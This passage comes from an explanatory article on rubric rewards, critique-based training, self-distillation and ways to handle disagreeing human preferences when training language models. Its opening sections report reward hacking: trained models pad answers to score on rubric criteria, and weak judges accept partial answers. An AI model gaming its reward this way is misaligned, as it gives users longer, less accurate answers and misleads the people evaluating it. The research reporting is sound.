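After training on the weighted sum, the model scored higher on coverage, but its appropriateness score fell by more than half. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria. Two AI judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers; one judge did so in about two thirds of comparisons and the other in 94 percent.

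The researchers could see the problem in the reward before training. When they edited the untrained model's answers to name a relevant item without discussing it, the reward rose by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points.

Adding up the scores for separate criteria encourages padding. Suppose a model reminds patients to drink fluids in 80 percent of its answers and, independently, judges the urgency of the case correctly in 20 percent. If each is worth 50 points, raising either rate by 10 percentage points adds 5 points to the average reward, and the reminder is much easier to learn. If the model instead gets 100 points only when it does both, its average reward starts at 16. Raising the reminder rate by 10 percentage points would then bring the average to 18, while the same increase in correct urgency judgments would bring it to 24.

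Tests did not support other explanations for the drop. Making the answers 42 percent shorter left appropriateness at 27.1, and changing the weights left it at 25.3. One overall score for the unchanged list did just as well as the rewritten groups, so the results do not show that "all or nothing" is the best rule. All the better methods avoid rewarding each item separately.

Strict rules also give the model less to learn from. When the researchers put all the criteria into one group, every response got the same reward in about two thirds of the sets that training compared, so the model could learn nothing from them. Every method left appropriateness well below its starting level. Scores from the rewritten groups are still added together, so a model can still gain by adding material. The harm also depends on the subject, since training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 11 points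 in science and 7 in dialogue but raised it by 16 in writing.

### What the list leaves out

A model can raise its score without improving, either because the judge makes mistakes or because the rubric omits something. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies then checked the judge's decisions.

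With the weak judge, many of the apparent gains were false. Early in medical training, the three checkers unanimously rejected 39 percent of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met, and this share later rose to 65 percent. The most common mistake was to accept a response that met only one part of a criterion with several parts. With the stronger judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

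Better judging did not solve the second problem. The three checkers preferred the medical model trained with the stronger judge on 86 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78 percent when they compared answers without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but 0.9 points lower for accuracy and 2.9 points lower for conciseness.

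About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward a response for including something, and less than 9 percent to criteria that check for errors or unwanted material. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead. The imbalance in weight is consistent with the results, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing it would prevent the decline. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that the arithmetic also matters, because changing it without rewording the criteria partly restored appropriateness.

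Rubrics can be useful even when they are a poor guide to success. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), AI agents passed a strict test of their final results in 6 percent of attempts. On the rubrics, 94 percent of attempts earned some credit, so rubric scores could distinguish between failures that the strict test scores the same. But the correlation between an attempt's rubric score and how often the agent passed was only 0.36.

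When a checklist misses a failure, the most direct fix is to add a criterion for it, though this works only if someone has noticed the failure. In early tests for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, models sometimes described the response they would give instead of giving it. The researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material.

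Other methods change the target during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that an independent measure of quality rose and then fell while the training score kept improving. It therefore leaves out a random selection of criteria each time, so that a model cannot rely on one easy trick. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the wording and weights of the criteria in response to the model's errors.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) introduce criteria one at a time in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. When they trained a model to write stories using a single criterion, such as a coherent plot, it kept improving on that criterion, but overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. They therefore add a new criterion every 100 steps and give it half the total weight, while the earlier ones share the rest. A frozen copy of the original model judges the stories by comparing them in pairs.

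After training with this method, Qwen3-4B's stories beat the original model's in 74 percent of comparisons judged by GPT-5.2, against 58 percent after training with the whole rubric and separate scores for each story. Most of the difference came from comparing stories in pairs, which on its own raised the figure to 70 percent. On HealthBench, where judges can check the criteria more easily, adding criteria gradually mattered more than pairwise comparison. Three professional annotators who had no part in the training also compared the stories and preferred the trained model's 70.5 percent of the time.

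## Feedback in words: what critiques add to a score

A rubric covers only the problems its writer thought to list. Someone who comments on an answer in her own words can point out a mistake nobody expected and suggest how to fix it.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained a language model on comments of this kind. Users want a good answer the first time, before anyone has criticized it, so the model gets critiques during training but has to do without them afterwards. Training works as follows:

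1. The model answers a question and receives a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.
2. A much larger model, the critic, reads the question and the answer and writes a critique of up to 200 words.
3. The original model reads its first answer and the critique, then writes a new answer, which also receives a reward.
4. Training updates the model. In the final test, it gets one attempt at each question and no critique.

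The obvious approach, training the model to earn high rewards on both attempts, mostly taught it to make good use of critiques. On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie, the model solved 64 percent of puzzles with a critique but only 35 percent without one. Ordinary training, with one attempt and a reward, reached 37 percent. The one exception was a puzzle called Binary Matrix, where training on both attempts raised first-attempt accuracy to 95 percent, against 12.5 percent for ordinary training.

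### Learning from revised answers

Song and colleagues propose two ways to improve a model's first attempt. One is self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own revised answers. Training makes the model more likely to give a good revised answer in reply to the original question, without seeing a critique.

The size of the change depends on how much better the revision is than the model's usual first attempt. Suppose the model tries a puzzle eight times and solves it twice, then reads critiques and solves it in all eight revisions. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the first attempts average 0.25, so each revision counts as 0.75 better. The usual method would compare each revision with the average revision, so every difference would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the corrections.

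The model wrote these revisions after reading a critique, and might almost never have written them without one. A correct calculation would weight each revision by how much less likely it was without the critique. These weights varied so much that they made training unstable, so Song and colleagues left them out and accepted some bias.

### Learning to predict the critique

The other method keeps the rewards on both attempts and also trains the model to predict what the critic will write about its answers. It is less obvious why this should help, since a model could predict a criticism without being able to fix the problem.

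One reason is that rewards contain little information when the model almost always fails. Before training, the model solved about one in 1,000 Binary Matrix problems, but every failure came with a critique. Song and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model early in training, that predicting critiques can change parts of the model's internal representation that rare rewards barely affect.

A model trained this way can also criticize its own answers when no critic is available. Its accuracy improved over the first few rounds of self-criticism and then levelled off.

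### Large gains on puzzles, small ones on mathematics

The model in training was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the critic, Qwen3-235B, was nearly 30 times as large. These are the results for a single attempt without a critique:

| Test | Before training | Rewards only | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
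| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (out of 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Song and colleagues think critiques help most when the test resembles the training. The same program generated the training and test puzzles, so the model practised on questions very similar to those in the test. Before the MATH500 test, it trained on DAPO, a separate collection of competition problems, and critiques added only two to four percentage points. Before WritingBench, which includes business and legal writing, it trained only on stories.

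AI judges scored the writing, so those results don't show that people would prefer it. The stories may also not have required changing the model. Feedback Descent, an existing method that uses comments to rewrite a model's instructions, scored 8.25 on LitBench, but on WritingBench it scored 5.30, below the untrained model.

### Replacing the critique with one word

The content of the critiques mattered, beyond any benefit from a second attempt or from being told that an answer was wrong. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence that stated only whether the previous answer was correct, learning from revisions worked worse on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves.

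But this test removes several things at once, because a critique can show where the mistake is, explain why it is a mistake, or give away the answer. Some of the published examples give away the answer. In Shortest Path, the model has to find a route through a grid with obstacles. It wrongly reported that no route existed, and the critic listed the squares of one. In an algebra problem, the model added 54,872 and 1,969 incorrectly, and the critic supplied the right total. The model needed only to copy these corrections.

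A critique of a Knights and Knaves answer was closer to pure diagnosis. The answer treated one islander, Avery, as truthful because of what Avery had said about someone else. The critique pointed out that this was circular and suggested testing each assumption for contradictions, without revealing who was lying. The revised answer identified all five islanders correctly, but its reasoning only mentioned a "process of elimination" and never worked through it.

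That revision would still earn the full reward, because the reward depends only on the final answer. The critique gave reasons to reject the first attempt, but the reward would be the same whether the second was backed by a sound argument or was a lucky guess.

### Feedback without a stronger critic

To see whether diagnosis helps without borrowed knowledge, we can look at feedback from a source that doesn't have the answer. A computer that runs a faulty program can report a division by zero on line 73, but it can't write the correct program. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, trained models on error messages like this without help from a larger model.

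In their method, the model rereads its attempt together with the feedback and, without writing a revised answer, recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token (a word or part of a word). Training then moves the model toward these new probabilities. In one example, the model wrote a program to list the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The model then gave a lower probability to the part of the program that set the end of the range, and the probabilities for most of the rest barely changed.

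On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, this raised accuracy to 48.8 percent, compared with 41.2 percent for training on rewards alone. In a shorter test of different kinds of feedback, accuracy was 39.9 percent with error messages alone, 42.6 percent when the model saw one of its own successful attempts at the same problem but no error messages, and 48.3 percent with both.

When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the recalculated values into one number for each answer, the method still beat reward-only training, though it did better with a separate value for each token. So a single number can be more useful if it draws on richer feedback.

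These gains look much less impressive on new problems. Hübotter and colleagues had trained and tested on the same programming problems, holding back only some of the checks that each program had to pass. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with half the problems set aside for testing. Accuracy on those unseen problems changed as follows:

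| Model | Rewards only | Self-distillation from feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 points | −2.5 points |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 points | −0.5 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 points | −9.9 points |

On the problems used in training, self-distillation raised accuracy by 17 to 18 points, even on checks the model had not seen, so it had learned to solve those particular problems. The pattern was similar for science questions, where the feedback was a correct answer from another attempt. After self-distillation on biology, Qwen3-8B did about as well in biology as with rewards alone. But its average accuracy in other subjects and in using software tools fell by 12.8 points, whereas reward-only training raised it by 1.2.

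This doesn't refute Song and colleagues, who tested their model on new puzzles. Their form of self-distillation rewards a revision only if it scores better than the usual first attempt, while the method of Hübotter and colleagues relies on the model's rereading without checking whether it leads to better answers. This difference could matter because a score may guard against misleading feedback, though Adhinarta and colleagues did not test this explanation.

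### Finding the mistake is a skill

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, gave models a correct solution and had them reread their own wrong answers. The recalculated probabilities barely changed in response to the errors and didn't reliably differ between right and wrong answers. Rereading may fail because it doesn't make the model look for its mistake.

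The models did better when they had to write a critique. Three critics read the same wrong answers from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, together with the same correct solutions. The table gives the share of answers in which each critic quoted a passage within five sentences of a genuine error:

| Critic | Logic puzzles | Mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 62% | 67% |
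| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 22% | 27% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, criticizing itself | 20% | 18% | 21% |

All three models had the solution, so GPT-5.2 won because it was better at finding where the reasoning went wrong and at quoting the text exactly, which the small models often failed to do. The strong critic in Song and colleagues' experiment may therefore have helped by diagnosing mistakes as well as by passing on answers. It had no reference solution, so it needed to be able to solve the problem as well as find the mistakes.

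When Maniparambil and colleagues gave the small model GPT-5.2's critiques, it did react to the errors on rereading. The quotations in the critiques mainly helped it find a mistake, while the explanations made it less likely to repeat the faulty text.

Critiques also made the model more likely to reconsider. When it was given a critique on the logic puzzles, a word such as "Wait" or "Actually" was its most likely next token at 24 percent of positions just after an error and 8 percent of other positions. When it was given only the correct solution, both figures were 5 percent.

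Researchers disagree about whether such words are worth keeping. Hübotter and colleagues present shorter answers as an advantage of their method. On one chemistry question, their model used 764 tokens and got the right answer, while the model trained on rewards used 5,549, wrote "Wait" 25 times and got it wrong. But *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) finds that this kind of training can impair models built to reason at length, because they depend on searching for alternatives and the training can damage that search. A model that has seen the solution doesn't need to hesitate, so it may be a mistake to train a model that hasn't seen it to imitate that confidence.

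### Rewriting the instructions

Feedback in words can also improve a system without changing the model. The GEPA method (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the instructions that a model receives. It runs the system on a few examples and collects the model's reasoning, its scores and any comments from the program that checks the answers. A language model reads these and proposes new instructions, which GEPA tests further if they raise the score on those examples.

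With Qwen3-8B, the average score across six tasks was 45.2 with the original instructions, 48.9 after reward-only training and 54.9 with GEPA. GEPA used about 3,900 attempts per task on average, and reward-only training used 24,000. On AIME-2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, reward-only training scored 38 percent and GEPA scored 32 percent.

The two tasks with the largest gains over reward-only training require a system to find several documents, and the feedback named the correct documents the system had missed. This reveals part of the answer, but only for the training questions. On a task about protecting private information, the feedback split the total score into the quality of the response and the amount of personal information leaked. GEPA scored 91.9 on that task, against 86.7 for reward-only training. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of feedback in words,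 because GEPA also differs from reward-only training in what it changes and how it searches.

Part of GEPA's success also comes from keeping scores on individual examples, which an average would hide. It tests each set of instructions on every example and keeps working on the sets that do best on at least one. Suppose one set solves the easy questions and another solves only a single hard one. A method that kept only the set with the highest average would discard the second, and with it whatever solved the hard question. When Agrawal and colleagues tried that simpler rule on four of the tasks, the average score was 54.9, compared with 61.3 for the full method.

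### Whose critique?

Most of these tasks have a right answer, so competent critics should eventually agree. Book recommendations are different, because a good suggestion for one reader may be a bad one for another.

In *More Than a Score*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a system to recommend products using comments from simulated customers. An AI model played each customer, drawing on that person's past reviews and other people's reviews of the product. In one example, the customer had read *The Hobbit* and *Harry Potter*, and the system suggested *Twilight*. The simulated customer gave it two stars out of five and asked for "less romance and more adventure." The system then suggested *The Lightning Thief*.

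For phones and accessories, the system's top ten suggestions included the product the real customer chose next 5.3 percent of the time, compared with 4.8 percent for a similar system trained only on rewards. When Chen and colleagues replaced the comments with "I like it" or "I do not like it", the results were about the same as with no comments. This agrees with the test in which Song and colleagues told their model only whether it was right.

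Comments from a randomly chosen customer about the same product produced worse results than no comments. A reason that helps a system serve one person can mislead it when it serves another, so a developer who collects critiques also needs to record who wrote each one.

However, the customers were simulated, and Chen and colleagues leave real customers' comments to future work. The critiques in the other experiments also came from AI models or from programs that check answers. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that GEPA could use explanations written by human graders. Song and colleagues expect real feedback to be noisy or subjective, and say developers will probably have to filter it. Filtering out careless comments makes sense, but filtering out subjective ones could remove disagreement that a developer needs to know about.

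Even if a developer keeps every critique, the reward can still determine which of two conflicting critiques a chatbot learns to follow. Suppose the chatbot advises Nadia on whether to choose law or music. One critic thinks its answer is too cautious, another thinks it is too rosy, and the chatbot writes a separate revision for each. A pooled reward model gives the bolder revision 0.6 and the more cautious one 0.4, while first attempts average 0.5. Learning from these revisions makes the bolder advice more likely and the cautious advice less likely, even though the chatbot made the change the second critic asked for.

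Predicting critiques might preserve more of the conflict, since a model could learn that the same answer draws both complaints. Song and colleagues used a single critic, so their experiments don't show whether predicting critiques would preserve it.

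## Feedback that keeps disagreement visible

A developer who sees annotators split evenly between responses A and B can't tell whether they are indifferent or strongly divided. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a third possibility as well, that people would rather not have chosen:

| Population | A wins | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | People who would rather not choose |
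|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form demands one | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In the first population, the developer can treat the responses as about equally good. In the second, it may be better to give different people different responses. In the third, the developer should ask a better question or let people decline to answer. But if each person answers once, anonymously, and has to choose one response, all three populations produce the same data, however many people take part.

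Asking some people the same question twice helps a developer measure lasting disagreement. The more firmly people hold opposing views, the more often two people's answers will differ compared with one person's answers to the repeated question. Letting people decline to answer separates those who waver from those who have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer needs both repeated answers and the option to decline to measure all three quantities: the average preference, the lasting disagreement and the share of people who would decline.

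They tested this on simulated questions, with 512 ordinary comparisons for each, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers from people who could decline. A program had to decide whether to ignore the disagreement, personalize or ask again. With ordinary comparisons alone, the program did little better than guessing, and it chose correctly with any reliability only when it had all three kinds of data. The simulation used the same assumptions as the proofs, so it doesn't show how real annotators behave.

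One of those assumptions is that a person's first and second answers are related only because they reflect the same underlying views. Someone who remembers her first answer and repeats it to seem consistent will appear to have a firm preference. Like a "tie" button, a "decline" button doesn't separate incomparable options from equal ones.

### Two questions per person

Two different questions can also reveal a split that one question hides. Suppose that half of a chatbot's users want formal answers, the other half want casual ones, and nobody cares about length. In another population, half want long answers, half want short ones, and nobody cares about formality. Any single comparison splits both populations evenly. Now ask each person two questions:

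1. Do you prefer a long formal answer or a short casual one?
2. Do you prefer a short formal answer or a long casual one?

In the first population, everyone picks the formal answer both times or the casual answer both times. In the second, everyone picks one formal and one casual answer. The totals for each question are still 50-50 in both populations, but no pair of answers occurs in both.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, given enough people. One comparison is enough if people also report whether their preference is strong. For example, if we ask who strongly prefers a formal answer to a casual one of the same length, half of the first population will say yes and nobody in the second will.

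The distribution of value among users matters if the developer cares about more than the average. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with a response worth 3 to half of the users and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but someone who wants to avoid serving some users badly would choose the first. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's values instead of adding them, also favours the first response, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

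The proofs assume that a person's value for a response is a weighted sum of its features, and that the developer can produce pairs of responses that differ in any combination of features. They also give everyone's weights the same overall size, so a person who barely cares about any feature counts as much as one who cares intensely. Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average value. The earlier proof about two annotators showed that even unlimited comparisons may not be enough without them.

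Many annotators already answer more than one question, but Ge and colleagues point out that preference datasets typically don't keep annotator identifiers. Without them, nobody can tell which answers came from the same person. Giving each annotator an arbitrary code would preserve this information without recording a name, although a long series of answers can still reveal a lot about someone.

### Picking the best of three

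Comparisons between pairs can hide which tastes go together. Suppose a restaurant offers tuna, fatty tuna and sea urchin. Half of its customers like both kinds of tuna about equally and dislike sea urchin. The other half like sea urchin and dislike both kinds of tuna about equally. Every pair of dishes splits the customers evenly, as it would if they ranked all three at random. But if each customer picks a favourite from all three, sea urchin gets 50 percent and each kind of tuna gets 25 percent, whereas with random rankings each dish would get a third.

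This affects which dishes should be on a menu of two. Sea urchin and tuna would give every customer something they like, whereas two kinds of tuna would do so for only half of them.

In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove that choices from sets of three can reveal how tastes for different options are correlated, while choices between pairs cannot. The proof assumes that the values people place on the options follow a bell-shaped distribution. On a dataset of real sushi rankings, a standard Bradley-Terry-style model recommended tuna and fatty tuna for a menu of two. A model trained on choices from sets of three recommended tuna and sea urchin, and more people in the test group found their favourite on that menu.

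The researchers also tested whether such a model could predict a person's choice between two items from her ranking of four others. On simulated data with strongly connected tastes, the standard model was right 50 percent of the time, the same as guessing, while the model trained on sets of three was right 79 percent of the time. Gains on real data were much smaller. When everyone had ranked the same kinds of sushi, accuracy rose from 66 to 68 percent, and for jokes and films the new model did no better than the standard one. Some items in these datasets are more popular than others, so a model can predict choices fairly well without any information about the individual.

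### How long people take to answer

Response times might show how strongly people feel, with no need for extra questions. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain quick decisions, a person gathers evidence for each option until the balance reaches a threshold, and then answers. The stronger her preference, the faster she tends to reach the threshold. If we ignore the times, the model gives the same choice probabilities as the Bradley-Terry formula.

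In an earlier example, 60 percent of annotators slightly preferred A and 40 percent strongly preferred B. A won 53 percent of the comparisons, although B was worth more on average. Under the drift-diffusion model, the annotators with the slight preference would on average take more than seven times as long to answer as those with the strong one.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this to estimate the average preference. They score each choice as +1 for A or −1 for B, then multiply the score by a weight that depends on response time and is largest for the fastest answers. The average of these weighted scores approaches the population's true average preference as the data grow, even if each person answers only once and anonymously.

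They tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum of money today and a larger sum a day to a year later. They first estimated each person's preferences separately and averaged them. They then removed the record of who made each choice and tried to recover that average from samples of up to 5,000 choices. On a measure of similarity where 1 is a perfect match, choices alone already came very close, scoring between 0.993 and 0.994. The method, which also uses response times, scored about 0.998.

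The method relies on everyone having the same threshold. If the 40 percent who prefer B are just hasty, their fast answers will make their preference look stronger than it is. In effect, the method assumes that strength of preference can be compared between people, as Ge and colleagues do when they fix the overall size of people's weights. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators and over time.

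Comparing two chatbot answers also takes much more reading than comparing two sums of money. An annotator may spend most of her time reading, so a slow response doesn't necessarily mean she is undecided. The standard datasets for training language models don't record response times, so there is little evidence yet on how well the method would work for them.

### A spread of scores for each response

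*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) keeps ordinary comparisons but changes the reward model so that it gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single score. In one version, the range is a bell curve with an average and a standard deviation. The predicted chance that response A beats response B is then the chance that a random draw from A's curve is higher than one from B's.

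Suppose response A's average score is 2 points higher than response B's. If both standard deviations are 0.5, A should win 99.8 percent of comparisons, but if both are 2, it should win only 76 percent. The model can therefore widen a response's curve when the response has a high average but loses more often than expected.

They tested the method on a set of human preferences from Anthropic. For half of the comparisons, annotators had judged which response was more helpful, and for the other half, which was less harmful. The reward model did not know which question the annotators had answered. The researchers then gave it pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. They counted how often it scored the harmful response above the safe one:

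| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Correctly picks the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curves, ranked by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curves, ranked by low score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Separate score levels, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
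| Separate score levels, ranked by low score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The "low score" is the first percentile, the level that a response's score falls below only 1 percent of the time. A harmful answer that one group of annotators rates highly and another rates very poorly has a low first percentile, even if its average is high. Adding a spread but still ranking responses by their average, rather than by this low score, produced more harmful choices than the standard model.

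The experiment measured which responses the reward model preferred, not what a chatbot would say after training. It also used a case where caution is clearly appropriate, because half of the disagreement came from judgments about harm. A poem that some readers love and others hate would also have a wide spread of scores, and ranking by the low end of those scores would place it below a poem that nobody minds.

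The spreads can also show that a dataset mixes different criteria. In the bell-curve version, the responses explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent when the researchers combined the two. A developer who saw this drop could look for missing information, such as the instructions each annotator received.

However, the estimated spread depends on the model's assumptions. Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per person is not enough to determine how widely preferences vary, even in their simplified setting. The spread also does not show who holds which view, and a developer would need to know that to protect a particular group.

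### Protecting the worst-served group

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. The students who need the grant care about it a great deal. We can give the two possible answers these values:

| Answer | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average | Worst-served group |
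|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 0.9 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.9 |
| Leaves it out | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

If everyone picks the answer they value more, the answer that leaves out the grant wins 80 percent of the comparisons, so a standard reward model scores it higher. A developer who knew how much people valued each answer would choose the one that mentions the grant, whether the aim was to maximize the average value or to protect the worst-served group.

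The two aims can conflict. If only 5 percent of the students had low incomes, an answer that left out the grant would have the higher average, 0.95 compared with 0.905. MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, trains a model to raise the average reward of whichever group is doing worst, so the model would still mention the grant. Halpern and colleagues list this method among several that train a separate reward model for each segment of the population.

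This is the rule that led the town council to build the pool, applied to groups instead of individuals. It has a similar drawback. If mentioning the grant lowered its value to the high-income students from 0.9 to 0.1, the rule would still require it, because 0.1 is more than 0. The rule also needs scores that can be compared across groups, which comparisons within each group do not provide.

The choice of groups can decide the outcome. Suppose equal numbers of experts, beginners and students use a chatbot, and the developer has to choose between a short technical answer and a longer plain one:

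| Answer | Experts | Beginners | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and technical | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Long and plain | 4 | 4 | 5 |

If the developer groups experts and beginners together as working adults, the technical answer averages 5 for the adults and 6 for the students. The plain answer averages 4 and 5, so the technical answer wins. If the developer instead groups beginners and students together as learners, the technical answer averages 3 for the learners, while the plain answer's lowest average is 4. The plain answer now wins, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

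Developers can define groups by demographics or by patterns in people's choices. An and Du describe methods that infer hidden types of annotator while training a separate policy for each. But people who share an age, income or nationality may want different things, and a pattern in past choices may not match any group that people would recognize.

Halpern and colleagues also describe a method that avoids fixed groups. It fits a small set of reward models, each with a share of the total, so that their combined choices match the percentages in the data. For the council's cycle over the library, park and pool, three reward models with equal shares could each represent one councillor's ranking. Together they would reproduce every two-to-one majority, which no single set of scores can do.

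A chatbot could then show the user several answers, write a statement that reflects all the views, or pick an answer from one reward model at random. But matching the percentages doesn't guarantee that the reward models describe real people. In the example of formality and length, a set of models based on either population would fit the single comparisons equally well.

### A lottery that no rival beats

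Nash learning from human feedback starts with a model that predicts how often people would prefer one response to another, rather than one that scores each response separately. It then looks for a policy whose responses people prefer to those of any other policy at least half the time, on average. For a fixed list of responses to one prompt, with no penalty for moving away from the original language model, such a policy is called a maximal lottery.

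In the council's cycle, the maximal lottery gives the library, park and pool a one-third chance each. Suppose a rival always proposes the library:

1. A third of the time, the lottery also picks the library. This counts as half a win.
2. A third of the time, it picks the park, which a third of the councillors prefer to the library.
3. A third of the time, it picks the pool, which two thirds prefer to the library.

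The average of 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3 is 1/2, so the rival does no better than the lottery. By symmetry, the same is true of a rival that always proposes the park or the pool, and therefore of any mixture of the three.

A rival can beat an uneven lottery. If the lottery gave the library a 50 percent chance and the park and the pool 25 percent each, a rival that always proposed the pool would win about 54 percent of the time.

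A standard reward model would give all three projects the same score, so training would not change how often the language model recommends each one. If it recommended the library 80 percent of the time before training, it would still do so afterward. The maximal lottery gives each project an equal chance, regardless of how often the original model recommended it, because the majorities are equally strong.

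However, a maximal lottery keeps disagreement visible only when no option beats all the others. In the colour example, blue beats both other colours, so the lottery always picks blue, even though 40 percent prefer red.

Nash learning also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. In the example of slight and strong preferences, A wins most comparisons, so the lottery always picks A, even though B is worth 1.57 times as much on average. The method's welfare guarantee allows this because it only limits the worst case. When people choose reliably, the best available average value is at most about β/2 times the lottery's. In this example β is 20, so the limit is about 10 times.

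According to Halpern and colleagues, the guarantee also holds when a penalty keeps the trained model close to the original, as long as we compare it only with policies that stay at least as close.

Nobody can list every response a chatbot might give, so developers approximate the target by self-play, training the model against responses from its own current or earlier versions. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't affect maximal lotteries, but adding near-copies can, however small the differences.

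Choosing at random suits some questions better than others. A user who asks for story ideas may like getting different ones each time, but a user who asks whether two medicines are safe together should get the correct answer every time, even if the annotators disagreed.

### A score for each person

A developer can also stop looking for one policy that serves everyone. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that a pooled reward serves an average user who may not exist. Some people want a short definition, others want a detailed explanation with examples, and a compromise may suit neither. Personalization would help people in the minority without making answers worse for anyone else.

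Training a complete reward model for each person would take far too much data. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that learn a few common components from everyone and then estimate how much weight each person gives them. In the earlier example of detail and warmth, one pooled set of weights reversed a unanimous preference, but two personal sets would predict every choice correctly. A new user's answers to a few comparisons could show which set fits her better.

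Other methods leave the language model unchanged and add a summary of the user's past requests and stated preferences to each prompt. Gârbacea notes that a long history may not fit in a prompt and that a summary loses details. These summaries can easily change the style of an answer but are less able to change how the model reasons.

Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 percent over models without personalization on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized language models. But the improvements were small on sushi and absent on jokes and films, which suggests that the benefit depends on the task. Knowing someone's history helps most when people differ a lot and their past choices predict what they want next.

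Personalization also needs more private information than the other methods. Response times can come from anonymous people, and linking two comparisons requires only a temporary code. A personal reward model needs a record of a user's choices, which can reveal her health, politics or income, and that record has to be kept for as long as she uses the model. The model also needs updating, because a beginner who likes simple explanations may soon learn enough to stop wanting them.

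A more serious problem is that people sometimes prefer answers that are bad for them. Suppose a user believes a false medical claim and rates answers higher when they support it. An accurate model of her preferences will learn to favor those answers too. Gârbacea accepts that personalization could trap people in filter bubbles, make their existing values harder to change or help a system manipulate them. She argues that developers can manage these risks with "bounded personalization", which adapts to individuals within safety limits that apply to everyone.

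*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) likewise suggests that a single policy may be better where a widely accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Under either proposal, a chatbot could explain the evidence on a vaccine in simple or technical language, but it should not tell one person that the vaccine works and another that it doesn't.

Somebody still has to decide where to set the limits, and people disagree about those too. If developers set them by pooling annotators' judgments of which answers are harmful, they face the same problems as with a single reward model. Personalization also cannot settle a decision that people have to make together. A chatbot could give Ann the best case for the library, Bob the best case for the park and Carla the best case for the pool, but the town can afford only one.
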